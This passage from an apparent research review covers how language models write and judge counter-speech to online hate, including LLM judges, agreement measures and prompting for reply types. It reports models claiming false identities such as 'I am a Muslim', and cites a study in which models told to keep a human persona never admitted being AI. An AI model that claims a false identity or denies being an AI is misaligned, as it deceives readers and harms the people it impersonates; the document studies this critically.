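|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for empathy and says people of all backgrounds contribute | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Calls the post racist and ignorant, then disputes it | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Asks whether it is fair to say this of a whole racial group | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Rebuts the claims about legal status and work in turn | 4.6 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

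The first reply is polite and well made but would fit almost any post, and only the relevance and suitability scores reflect this. The question gets the lowest possible score for coherence because the definition of coherence requires evidence. Questions and jokes will therefore lose points on this scale however well they work.

Other teams rate different qualities. Jones and colleagues rated replies on specificity, opposition to the post, relatedness, toxicity and fluency. None of these lists includes whether the reply sounds human, which Song and colleagues consider critical to its effect.

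The alternative to a scale is a paired comparison, in which a rater sees two replies and picks the better one. This is easier than deciding between a 3 and a 4, but it doesn't show how much better the winner is or whether either reply is any good. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of systems, and 9 systems require 36 comparisons for every post.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

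Raters disagree, and some of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

Suppose an expert and a model each compare the same 100 pairs of replies, A and B (the figures are invented). The expert calls 50 pairs a tie and prefers each reply in 25. The model calls 52 a tie and prefers each reply in 24. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, the expert and the model would agree on 0.50 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.38 of the pairs. If they agree on 0.60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.35. A model that answered "tie" every time would agree with the expert on half the pairs, but its kappa would be 0.

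For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts close scores as partial agreement. With linear weights, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate" and up to 0.80 "substantial".

Human raters often don't agree very closely with one another, and an automatic judge can hardly be expected to match their ratings more closely than they match each other's. Zubiaga and colleagues had three people compare the same pairs of replies, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.42 for posts from CONAN and 0.58 for posts from MultiCONAN. The experts in CSEval began at 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for any number of raters. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.68 on a new batch, though they still disagreed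 most about suitability.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives the post, the reply and a definition of the quality to assess, and outputs a score or a choice. This method needs no reference reply and takes the post into account.

In an early study by Jones and colleagues, the scores of four judges correlated with those of crowd workers at between 0.66 and 0.82. But the replies came from ChatGPT, a smaller chat model called Vicuna, and a fine-tuned DialoGPT whose output was often incoherent, so a judge could get a high correlation largely by telling fluent replies from incoherent ones. For ChatGPT's replies alone, the human scores varied so little that Jones and colleagues considered the correlation uninformative. They also found that GPT-4 tended to underrate Vicuna's replies, possibly because they differed from what GPT-4 would write.

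#### A tournament between systems

Zubiaga and colleagues used JudgeLM, an open model trained on GPT-4's assessments of other models' answers, to rank systems rather than score individual replies. They compared four models, each with and without fine-tuning, and treated the human-written replies from the datasets as a ninth system. For each post, JudgeLM compared every pair of replies. The preferred reply earned its system one point, and a tie gave each system half a point. This produced 82,008 comparisons over 2,278 posts. People judged 720 of these comparisons, covering 20 posts.

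On those 720 contests, the judge's ranking of the nine systems had a reported rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, compared with 0.50 for BERTScore, the best of the older measures. The published scores don't quite support the 0.88, because Zubiaga and colleagues list the human-written replies third in the judge's ranking when those replies have only the sixth-highest score. Moving them to sixth place lowers the correlation to 0.70. This is still higher than BERTScore's, but nine systems is a small sample for a correlation.

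People gave the human-written replies 17.6% of all their points, but JudgeLM gave them 9.0%. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM scored long, detailed replies higher, whereas people preferred short, direct ones. JudgeLM also rewarded replies that cited research, though it could not check whether the research existed. LLaMA-2 Chat got 11.1% of the points from JudgeLM and 7.3% from people, perhaps because JudgeLM gave high scores to replies that opened with an apology and a refusal to promote hate, even though these refusals were not counter-speech.

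#### Calibrating a judge on expert scores

Hengle and colleagues tried to bring judges' scores closer to the experts' by improving the judges' instructions. They showed a model some rated replies and had it draft a list of steps for scoring each quality. They kept the drafts whose scores best matched the experts' on 500 replies, then showed the model the three replies where the scores differed most and had it revise the steps.

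With a plain prompt, GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with the experts' across the four qualities. The calibrated steps raised it to 0.58. The open-weight models did much worse, with Mistral reaching 0.34 and Llama 3 reaching 0.28 after calibration. For coherence, both were roughly level with ROUGE-L, so using an LLM as a judge isn't necessarily better than measuring word overlap, and the results depend heavily on which model is used.

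### Twelve judges against the experts

The most thorough test so far is *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026). It covered 12 open-weight models from six families, with 7 billion to 141 billion parameters. Each model judged the four CSEval qualities separately under three kinds of prompt. One gave only a definition, another added rated examples, and the third listed questions to consider.

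The replies were 1,400 of the human-written references in CSEval, which the experts had also rated. In one part of the study, the models scored each reply. In the other, they saw two replies and answered A, B or tie. There were 454 pairs of replies to the same post and 7,047 pairs of replies to different posts about the same group. The experts had never compared replies directly, so Alali and colleagues derived the correct answers from the experts' scores, counting equal scores as a tie. They converted the models' scores into choices by the same rule.

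| Test | Best result | Model and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, weighted kappa | 0.19 | Qwen 2.5 72B, coherence |
| Scores, rank correlation | 0.43 | Mixtral 8×22B, aggressiveness |
| Direct choices, same post, kappa | 0.25 | Qwen 2.5 72B, coherence |
| Scores converted into choices, same post, kappa | 0.35 | Qwen 2.5 72B, coherence |

Qwen's rank correlation for coherence was 0.42, almost as high as Mixtral's best. A model can have a fair rank correlation and a very low kappa because rank correlation reflects only the order of the replies. If the experts give three replies 1, 2 and 3 and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the order is perfect but every score is two points too high.

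Converting scores into choices removes that kind of shift, which may be partly why it worked well for Qwen. Ties may be another reason. The experts gave equal coherence scores in half of the pairs from the same post. Two whole-number scores can easily be equal, while a model that has to choose may rarely call a tie. Across all 144 combinations, however, neither method was reliably better.

No model's scores for suitability were better than chance, and suitability is the quality that matters most to someone about to post a reply. Neither examples nor extra questions reliably improved the scores.

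These figures may not show how well LLM judges work in general. Four of the models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations. One of them, Command R 7B, reached a kappa of 0.22 when it chose between replies, so it could tell some of them apart. The constant score might come from the software that restricted the models' output to a valid number.

The expert scores look odd too. People wrote these replies to answer specific posts, yet 80% scored 1 or 2 for relevance and 95% scored that low for coherence. The two human-written replies Hengle and colleagues print as examples scored between 4 and 5 on both. If the labels are unreliable, even a good judge would agree with them poorly.

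The study also covers only human-written replies, while judges mostly score generated ones, which differ in style and perhaps more widely in quality. Alali and colleagues left out closed models because their results are hard to replicate, and the models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025. The best judges available in late 2026 could well do better, but checking this would require comparing them with experts.

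#### Agreement between models

The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. When choosing the more coherent of two replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76, while OLMo and the experts had a kappa of 0.21. The models probably share preferences that the experts don't, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

This is a problem for the common practice of validating judges by showing that they agree with one another. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) does this for the three models that score its generated replies. The judges have 8 or 9 billion parameters each, and two of them also wrote replies for the study. One of the three is Llama 3.1 8B, which gave nearly everything a 1 in the tests by Alali and colleagues, as did other models. The study's prompt does tell the judges to use the full scale, which might prevent that.

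### Ranking systems and judging single replies

A judge that is unreliable on single replies can still rank systems correctly, because random errors cancel out in an average. For example, say every reply from system A deserves a 3.5, every reply from system B deserves a 3.0, and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 (these figures are also invented). If the judge scored one reply from each system, it would put A ahead about 59% of the time. If its scores were averaged over 100 replies from each, A would come out ahead about 99% of the time.

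Averaging scores over many replies doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias. If a judge adds half a point to every long reply, a system that writes long replies gains half a point, however many replies the judge scores. JudgeLM's low score for the human-written replies looks like the result of such a bias.

Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, tested whether classifiers that accurately detect particular features of a reply also rank models accurately. Six models generated replies, two experts labelled 100 from each model for every feature, and the team compared the classifiers' rankings of the models with the experts'. The classifier for pointing out hypocrisy had the lowest F1 score, 0.64, but its ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.87, equivalent to putting 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the right order. The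 classifier for empathy had a higher F1 score, 0.81, but its ranking wasn't reliably better than chance. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend checking a classifier's rankings against human ones before using it to compare models.

CSEval also reports good rankings, but the evidence is weaker. Hengle and colleagues had people rank different models' replies to the same post and compared the results with the judges' rankings. The judges scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on NDCG, a measure that has a maximum of 1 and gives most weight to the top places. With short lists, even a random order can get a high NDCG score. If five replies are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a random order scores 0.86 on average.

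An automatic judge may be enough for choosing a model if its ranking of models has been validated. A charity worker deciding whether to post a particular draft needs a reliable assessment of that one reply. For individual replies, the best published correlation with experts on suitability is 0.57, from GPT-4 after calibration.

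## How good are zero-shot replies compared with those of older models?

The printed examples leave little doubt that chat models write better counter-speech from an instruction alone than GPT-2 and its contemporaries did. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because, in the largest comparison, classifiers did most of the scoring and ChatGPT received an instruction that the older models did not.

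### Before ChatGPT

*Towards Automatic Generation of Messages Countering Online Hate Speech and Microaggressions* (Ashida and Komachi, 2022) compares GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, an open model much smaller than GPT-3. Its first prompt contained no counter-speech. It described a friendly AI assistant, showed the assistant and a user exchanging greetings, and ended with the user asking why bisexuals can't just pick a side. GPT-2 answered with a row of underscores and GPT-Neo with question marks.

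GPT-3 wrote a fluent paragraph that said bisexual people are attracted to both genders, added that others consider bisexuality a phase, and left everyone to decide for themselves. Ashida and Komachi rightly count this as meaningful output, but it gives the prejudice equal weight. The prompt tested conversation more than counter-speech because it didn't ask for an objection.

The main experiment was few-shot, with prompts that included an instruction to generate counter-speech and five example pairs. The models answered 306 hateful posts and 42 microaggressions, which are everyday slights that the speaker may not intend. Three crowd workers judged whether each reply was inoffensive, opposed the post, and was informative. GPT-3 did best. The weakest model met all three standards in about 15% of its replies to the hateful posts. On the microaggressions, more than half of the replies from GPT-2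 and GPT-Neo were offensive or failed to disagree.

The workers did not have to check facts, and they passed a reply from GPT-2 claiming that Down's syndrome is not a disability. One of GPT-3's printed successes should also be discounted, because it copies the last of the five examples in the prompt word for word. The reply answers a post about a "Muslim invasion" of London and accuses the post's writer of wanting second-class citizens who work and keep silent. The workers were therefore rating a human expert's sentence. Zero-shot prompting rules out this kind of copying because the prompt contains no examples.

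Ashida and Komachi also found that the decoding settings could change whether GPT-2's reply opposed or supported a post. Given a post about illegal immigrants, GPT-2 generated "You are a racist" when the software always chose the most likely token, but generated a call to deport the immigrants when the software chose tokens at random. Across 50 test posts, random sampling made the replies from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo longer and more fluent, but more of them agreed with the hateful post.

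### ChatGPT and nine older models

Saha and colleagues gave the models no examples. They tested GPT-2, DialoGPT and Flan-T5 in three sizes each, from about 80 million to 760 million parameters, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The posts came from the test portions of four datasets, with 500 each from Gab and Reddit and a fifth of the posts in CONAN and MultiCONAN. For CONAN that is only about 80 posts, many of them rewordings of one another.

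In each cell below, the first number is ChatGPT's average and the second is the best average among the nine older models.

| Source of posts | Counter-speech score | Counter-argument score | Toxicity (lower is better) | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCONAN | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 30 / 72 |
| CONAN | 0.89 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 32 / 71 |
| Gab | 0.90 / 0.31 | 0.46 / 0.56 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 30 / 68 |
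| Reddit | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 29 / 74 |

ChatGPT did better than the older models on some metrics and worse on others, although the paper's abstract describes it as much better "across all metrics". It had a large lead on the counter-speech classifier and came first on all three measures of similarity to the reference replies. On counter-argument, it led only for MultiCONAN and came last of the ten models on Gab and Reddit. At least one older model was less toxic on every dataset. ChatGPT's replies were also hard to read, with a reading ease of about 30, a level usually associated with university graduates. They were the least varied, scoring 0.64 to 0.69 for diversity, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for the older models.

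Some of ChatGPT's lower scores are less serious than they look, because a measure that ranks incoherent replies above ChatGPT's is probably at fault. DialoGPT had the highest counter-argument score on Reddit (0.61), but the counter-speech classifier gave the same replies 0.08. One DialoGPT reply printed in the paper, to a post about Muslims taking over, begins with "lol" and rambles about a reference and a lost irony. The reading-ease formula doesn't measure whether such text makes sense.

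Among the older models, GPT-2 had the highest counter-speech scores, between 0.28 and 0.56. Flan-T5 followed with 0.23 to 0.43, and DialoGPT never scored above 0.16. Flan-T5 could produce a recognisable objection. In the printed example, it answers a demand that Muslims leave Europe with a formal declaration against discrimination on grounds of race, religion or origin.

#### Did size make the difference?

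Saha and colleagues' results for the smaller models give little support to their view that ChatGPT's advantage comes from scale. Going from the smallest GPT-2 to one more than six times larger lowered the counter-speech score on MultiCONAN from 0.56 to 0.48 and raised toxicity from 0.13 to 0.19. Toxicity also rose by about 30% on Gab and Reddit. DialoGPT and Flan-T5 showed no consistent improvement with size either.

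The rise in toxicity makes sense because GPT-2 is trained to continue documents. A larger version should be better at matching the tone of the preceding text, which here is a hateful post.

ChatGPT is far larger than any of these models, so scale might still matter beyond the range they cover. But ChatGPT also had instruction tuning and training on human preferences, which GPT-2 and DialoGPT lacked, and the study can't separate the effects of that training from those of scale.

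#### An instruction for only one model

The bigger problem with the comparison is that ChatGPT alone received an instruction, while the other nine models got only the post.

The lack of an instruction may not have mattered much for GPT-2, which was not trained to follow requests. Flan-T5 was, but a bare post gave it no request to follow. In Piot and Parapar's experiment, LLaMA-2 hardly ever objected to the CONAN posts without an instruction and always did with one. Flan-T5 probably would not improve that much, but its scores here are best read as a lower bound on what it could do with an instruction.

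ChatGPT would probably have done well without the system prompt, since a later version of GPT-3.5 objected to most of the posts without it in the same experiment.

The decoding settings may have held the older models back too. Saha and colleagues sampled tokens at a high temperature, and random sampling made GPT-2 side with the hateful posts in Ashida and Komachi's trial. ChatGPT had the same temperature, but random sampling does less harm to the replies of a model trained to refuse and object.

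#### What a counter-speech score of 0.9 means

The counter-speech classifier makes many mistakes. It also scores each reply without the post as input, so a polite paragraph about respect would score well as a reply to any post.

*CROWDCOUNTER*, a later paper from the same group, allows a better check because Saha and colleagues ran the same classifier on replies written by people. These averaged 0.48 for Gab and 0.49 for Reddit, just over half of ChatGPT's scores for posts from the same sources.

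Some of that gap may reflect weaker replies, because the crowd workers who wrote them often just asked the user to stop using a word. But the replies in *CROWDCOUNTER*, which had to pass checks for length, grammar and repetition, averaged only 0.51. The writers were all paid to produce counter-speech, yet the classifier scored their replies well below ChatGPT's, which got about 0.9. It is probably responding in part to ChatGPT's style.

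The counter-argument classifier does worse on the same check. It gave the human replies 0.47 for Gab and 0.44 for Reddit. ChatGPT came last among the models on both, but its scores of 0.46 and 0.50 are about level with the human ones. DialoGPT's rambling replies scored higher than both ChatGPT's and the human replies.

#### The expert ratings

Saha and colleagues asked hate speech experts to rate some replies from 1 to 5. They chose one classifier score, for counter-speech, and one measure of similarity to the reference, BLEURT. For each, they took 25 replies from the top of the range and 25 from the bottom. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.45 for the counter-speech score and 0.56 for BLEURT. Saha and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measures are reliable.

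That is generous. Comparing the extremes makes a correlation look stronger than it is, because it leaves out all the middling replies that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve and that each group of 25 stands for the top or bottom 5% of replies. A correlation of 0.45 between the extremes would then correspond to about 0.23 across all replies. (The real scores don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.)

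The experts' ratings aren't broken down by model either, so they give no direct human verdict on ChatGPT against GPT-2.

### When people choose between replies

Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2023), in *What Makes Good Counterspeech?*, provide something closer to that verdict. They collected 60 hateful tweets from April 2023, 15 each on race, immigration, Muslims and Jews, and produced three replies to every tweet:

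- A small GPT-2, fine-tuned to spot the target of a post and the claim it implies, supplied the words for the gaps in a set of 20 template replies.
- GPT-3 filled the same gaps zero-shot.
- ChatGPT wrote freely, with only a request for a short piece of counter-speech of fewer than 40 words.

A filled template might read "Please don't say immigrants are invaders. The immigrants are human, just like us."

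The team made mock screenshots of each exchange and showed them to 29 people recruited online. Everyone read all 60 conversations and picked a favourite reply to each tweet, for a total of 1,740 choices.

| | GPT-2 with templates | GPT-3 with templates | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite reply | 16.8% | 35.1% | 40.9% |
| Fully understood the post | 59.4% | 76.0% | 72.8% |
| Mentioned the correct target | 84.1% | 90.7% | 62.8% |
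| Would make the targets feel better (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.40 | 3.45 |
| Would help others empathise (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.50 |

In the remaining 7.3% of cases, the participants liked none of the replies. A few said that the replies were too soft for such an extreme post, or that the user should simply be banned.

ChatGPT clearly beat the fine-tuned GPT-2. Its lead over GPT-3 was much smaller, and the differences in understanding and in both ratings of effect were not statistically significant. This is surprising, because GPT-3 contributed only a few words to a stock reply. The small gap suggests that much of the progress since GPT-2 came from working out what a post implies, and that less came from ChatGPT's freedom to write its own sentences.

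ChatGPT's figure for mentioning the target is low because it wasn't prompted to do so, whereas the templates had a slot for the target. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT's replies used much the same wording from one topic to the next. This agrees with the low diversity scores in the larger study, and the 29 people had plenty of opportunity to notice the repetition, since each read 60 of these replies.

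All three systems got modest ratings for effect. The best average was 3.50, halfway between neutral and mild agreement, and the raters were onlookers guessing how other people would feel.

### How fine-tuned models compare

The older models in Saha and colleagues' zero-shot study had no training on counter-speech, which was not how people normally used them. *CROWDCOUNTER* supplies the missing comparison. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned one size each of DialoGPT and Flan-T5, as well as LLaMA-2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained each model separately on replies from Gab, Reddit and their new dataset, then tested it on other posts from the same source. Here are the counter-speech scores when they asked for no particular type of reply, with the human replies and the earlier zero-shot ChatGPT results for comparison:

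| Writer | Gab | Reddit | *CROWDCOUNTER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat, fine-tuned | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.90 | 0.85 | not tested |

Fine-tuning helped the older models a lot. Before it, the same size of DialoGPT had scored 0.08 on Gab, and Flan-T5 had scored 0.23. After it, Flan-T5's replies scored about the same as the human replies it was trained on. This is roughly what one would expect when a model learns to imitate examples, and it may explain why none of the fine-tuned models came near ChatGPT on a classifier that seems to give ChatGPT's style high scores.

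The Llama results are harder to explain. These models are newer and about 30 times larger than Flan-T5, yet they scored half as high on Gab and had lower language quality on all three datasets. Saha and colleagues compressed them to 4 bits per weight to save memory, which they acknowledge may have hurt performance. They also trained the Llama models for two passes through the data, compared with five for the others.

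Llama 3's score more than doubled when it was trained on the *CROWDCOUNTER* replies instead of the Gab ones. The posts changed along with the replies, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better replies. The study includes no zero-shot Llama replies, so these scores don't measure how well Llama writes counter-speech without this training, or show whether the training made the models' replies better or worse.

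### Four languages in 2025

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. A 2025 shared task, a competition on common data held with the COLING conference, added Basque, Italian and Spanish. For each language, the organisers provided 396 pairs of posts and replies for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The posts came from MultiCONAN, the replies were newly written, and each pair included five sentences of background knowledge for the systems to use.

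Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, entered three versions of Llama 3. They fine-tuned the base model and the instruction-tuned model, then trained the base model further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of good and bad replies to raise the probability of the good reply relative to the bad one. JudgeLM gave the entries points, as in the tournament that Zubiaga and colleagues designed. The points come from contests with other entries, so they are comparable only within a language.

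| Language | Base model, fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned model, fine-tuned | Base model with preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 990 | 1,191 |
| Basque | 1,107.5 | 1,158 | 1,145 |
| Italian | 830 | 905.5 | 1,004 |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 845 | 873 |

Wadhwa and colleagues write that preference training did best on every measure, but in their JudgeLM results it ranked first only in English and Italian, and second in Basque and Spanish. In English it also increased the average reply length from about 30 to 43, and JudgeLM is known to score long replies higher. Length can't fully explain the results, though, because the Spanish replies grew by a similar amount and still ranked second.

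For the preference training, the team had GPT-4o write sentences supporting the hateful post and used them as the rejected replies. A model can learn to avoid such sentences without learning to tell a dull rebuttal from a good one.

The printed replies support this. One post calls Jews less than animals. The background sentences for it cover the equal dignity of all human beings and, irrelevantly, the futility of defining a supreme entity. All three versions of Llama 3 included both ideas in their replies, and none mentioned Jews. In another example, the preference-trained model generated the claim that most members of ISIS are not Muslims. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as an improvement on the plain fine-tuned model's reply, which made the sensible point that the violence of a few doesn't make all Muslims guilty.

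Measures of word overlap make Basque look much worse than the other languages. The best ROUGE-L score was 31% in Basque, compared with 52% in English. Part of the gap may come from the language itself, because Basque adds endings to words where English uses separate words. "House", "in the house" and "from the house" are *etxe*, *etxean* and *etxetik*, which a measure that looks for identical words treats as unrelated. Models also have far less Basque text to learn from. *CODEOFCONDUCT at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2025), which reached the top of the Basque ranking, also used a fine-tuned model.

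Wadhwa and colleagues justify training Llama 3 by arguing that off-the-shelf models give generic answers. They didn't enter a version without that training in any of the four languages, so their results don't test this argument.

### Testing newer models

The models in these comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* includes newer ones, the multilingual models EuroLLM and Ministral. The counter-speech classifier would be nearly useless for judging the strongest models of late 2026, because the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT already scored 0.95 on MultiCONAN, which leaves room for a gain of only 0.05. Showing people two replies to the same post, one from GPT-3.5 and one from a current model, would avoid that limit. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 60 tweets and 29 readers were enough to detect a large difference.

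## Can the prompt choose the kind of reply?

A charity worker might want a joke in reply to one post and a correction in reply to another. Researchers have tried to control the kind of reply by giving the model the reply's opening words, naming the kind they want, assigning the model a role, or describing the stereotype behind the post. All of these change the output, but often not in the way the researchers intended.

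### Starting the reply for the model

In their zero-shot comparison of ChatGPT with older models, Saha and colleagues also tested type prompts, which are short openings meant to produce a particular kind of reply. A reply that starts with "Are you aware of", for example, should turn into a question. They picked each opening at random from a list for the kind of reply they wanted. For GPT-2, DialoGPT and Flan-T5, they placed the opening after the hateful post and let the model continue. They told ChatGPT to start its reply with those words.

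They drew up the lists from 1,460 replies that earlier teams had labelled by kind, and did so in three ways:

- **Written by hand:** Two of the researchers read the replies and wrote two or three openings for each kind, such as "This is funny" for humour and "I also belong" for affiliation.
- **Most frequent:** They took the first four words of every reply, counted exact matches, and kept the five most common openings for each kind. One for affiliation was "I am a christian".
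- **Nearest to cluster centres:** They grouped replies with similar meanings and took the first four words of the most typical ones.

The clustering works like this for each kind of reply:

1. An embedding model turns every reply into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Replies with similar meanings end up close together.
2. An algorithm called k-means places $k$ centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. This reduces the total squared distance between the points $x$ in each cluster $C_j$ and its centre $\mu_j$:

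$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

3. More clusters nearly always mean a smaller total, so the researchers look for the "elbow", the value of $k$ after which the total falls much more slowly. They ended up with 15 to 18 clusters for each kind.
4. They keep the ten largest clusters and take the three replies closest to each centre.
5. The first four words of those replies give 30 openings.

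This method is elaborate for such small sets of replies. Affiliation had only 70 replies in 16 clusters, about four per cluster, so the 30 openings came from over 40% of the set. The clusters also reflect the meaning of whole replies, which the first four words may not convey. One opening for humour was "i bet she got", and one for denouncing was "why is the hate", which looks more like the start of a question than a denunciation.

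### How often ChatGPT produced the requested kind

Saha and colleagues measured success by type precision, the share of replies that a classifier assigns to the requested kind. If they ask for 100 humorous replies and the classifier labels 20 of them as humour, type precision is 0.20. Without an opening, type precision is the share of replies of each kind that the model produces by default.

These are ChatGPT's lowest and highest scores across the four sources of posts (MultiCONAN, CONAN, Reddit and Gab):

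| Requested kind | No opening | Written by hand | Most frequent | Cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.02–0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Denouncing | 0.09–0.64 | 0.39–0.71 | 0.30–0.66 | 0.43–0.69 |
| Facts | 0.28–0.88 | 0.62–0.93 | 0.65–0.96 | 0.52–0.87 |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | 0.01–0.10 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.07–0.12 |
| Humour | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
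| Questions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |

Frequent openings helped most clearly with affiliation, raising type precision from under 0.1 to about 0.5. For facts, they raised it to between 0.75 and 0.96 on three of the sources. On Gab, ChatGPT already scored 0.88 without openings, and every set of openings lowered the score. Precision for humour and questions stayed near zero throughout.

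"Facts" here means a factual style. Saha and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim the statements are true, and a made-up statistic would count as much as a real one.

The classifier is another reason for caution. Its F1 score was 0.84 for facts and affiliation but only 0.59 for hypocrisy, so the low hypocrisy scores may partly be due to classification errors. It was also trained on a different part of the same collection of labelled replies that supplied the openings. If many affiliation replies in the training data start with "I am a", the classifier's label may depend more on the opening than on the rest of the reply.

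The question scores are the strangest, because the classifier was best at recognising questions, with an F1 score of 0.97, and an opening such as "Are you aware of" almost forces a question. Perhaps ChatGPT followed its question with several sentences of explanation, which the classifier labelled as something else. If so, the openings produced questions, but the replies were mostly explanation.

One baseline also contains an error. ChatGPT's six scores on CONAN without an opening add up to 1.06, which is impossible if each reply gets one label. This casts some doubt on the paper's remark that every opening made ChatGPT worse at denouncing on CONAN, since that remark relies on one of those six scores.

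DialoGPT, one of the older models, appeared much funnier than ChatGPT, with a humour score of up to 0.75 after a handwritten opening. But the printed example starts with "This is funny" and rambles on to Donald Trump without making a joke. DialoGPT scored 0.47 for humour on Reddit and Gab even without an opening, so the classifier may be scoring informal or incoherent writing as humour.

### When the model claims an identity

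Affiliation openings have the model claim to belong to a group. One of ChatGPT's printed replies answers a post that calls women subhuman and says they should not be allowed to vote. The reply begins "I am a Muslim" and says that Islam values men and women equally, though the post had not mentioned Islam. Saha and colleagues list this reply under facts, so unless that label is a misprint, false identities also appear outside affiliation replies.

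ChatGPT has no religion, and its claim to be Muslim becomes a lie if a non-Muslim posts the reply unedited. This lie is in one respect worse than a wrong statistic, because readers can look up a statistic but usually can't check a stranger's religion. They may give the reply more weight because they take it as personal testimony. If the deception came out, it would embarrass the charity and could make people suspicious of real Muslims who reply to such posts.

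A reviewer can solve this problem only by checking whether the claimed identity matches their own. A Muslim volunteer could post the reply honestly, but a non-Muslim colleague would have to rewrite it, perhaps as a statement about what many Muslims believe. A safer prompt would tell the model who will post the reply, or forbid first-person claims about identity. An "AI-generated" label would warn readers, but it wouldn't make the claim true.

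Later models can make the same mistake without being given an opening. In the study by Ngueajio and colleagues, GPT-4o mini, like Command R7B, replied as the woman under attack when it told one user that the words "reflect more about you than they do about me".

A suspicious reader also can't rely on the model to admit that it is an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions to keep up a human persona. It put five challenges to each model 20 times, including "Are you a bot?" and a demand that it admit to being an AI. None of the models admitted it in any of the 300 sessions. An affiliation opening is a weaker instruction than an order to pose as a human, but an automated account that used one and kept replying would raise the same concern.

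### Naming the kind of reply

A prompt can name and define the kind of reply instead of supplying its opening. *CROWDCOUNTER* tests this in the most detail, but it uses fine-tuned models, so it shows what naming a kind can do after training on examples. Saha and colleagues trained DialoGPT, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2 and Llama 3 on 2,147 comment-reply pairs in which crowd workers had written a specified kind of reply. At test time, the prompt defined all the kinds and named the one to write.

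Their list of kinds adds warnings of consequences to the earlier one and leaves out facts, which they did not consider a recommended strategy. Its "shaming" and "contradiction" roughly correspond to denouncing and hypocrisy in the earlier list. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) points out that such differences limit comparisons between studies.

Two classifiers checked whether the replies were of the requested kind. With a fine-tuned Flan-T5, the score fell if the classifier identified other kinds as well as the requested one. With GPT-4, a reply counted as a match if the requested kind was among those it found. The table gives the range across the four models, along with the percentage change in toxicity and language quality (grammar, repetition and coherence) compared with a prompt that named no kind.

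| Requested kind | Match, Flan-T5 | Match, GPT-4 | Toxicity | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.76–0.94 | 0.92–0.99 | −65% to −29% | −15% to 0% |
| Questions | 0.68–0.92 | 0.89–0.96 | +19% to +88% | −12% to 0% |
| Empathy or affiliation | 0.11–0.32 | 0.37–0.84 | −55% to +14% | −4% to +10% |
| Humour | 0.25–0.31 | 0.06–0.17 | 0% to +47% | −8% to +5% |
| Contradiction | 0.02–0.05 | 0.70–0.87 | 0% to +31% | −7% to +7% |
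| Shaming | 0.00 | 0.27–0.43 | −29% to +14% | −18% to +2% |

According to both classifiers, the models could write warnings and questions on request. Both kinds are easy to recognise, and warnings are quite formulaic. The crowd workers' warnings often included the words "online", "banned" and "permanent", and the models' printed warnings mostly tell the user that they could be banned or that the internet never forgets. The models' warnings also varied less than any other kind of reply they wrote.

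Both classifiers also found that humour was rare. Their scores for contradiction differ too much to show whether the models succeeded. Neither classifier is very reliable, as each had an F1 score of only 0.49 on replies that people had labelled. Flan-T5's score of zero for shaming might result from mismatched labels, because some of its training data came from teams that called this kind of reply "denouncing".

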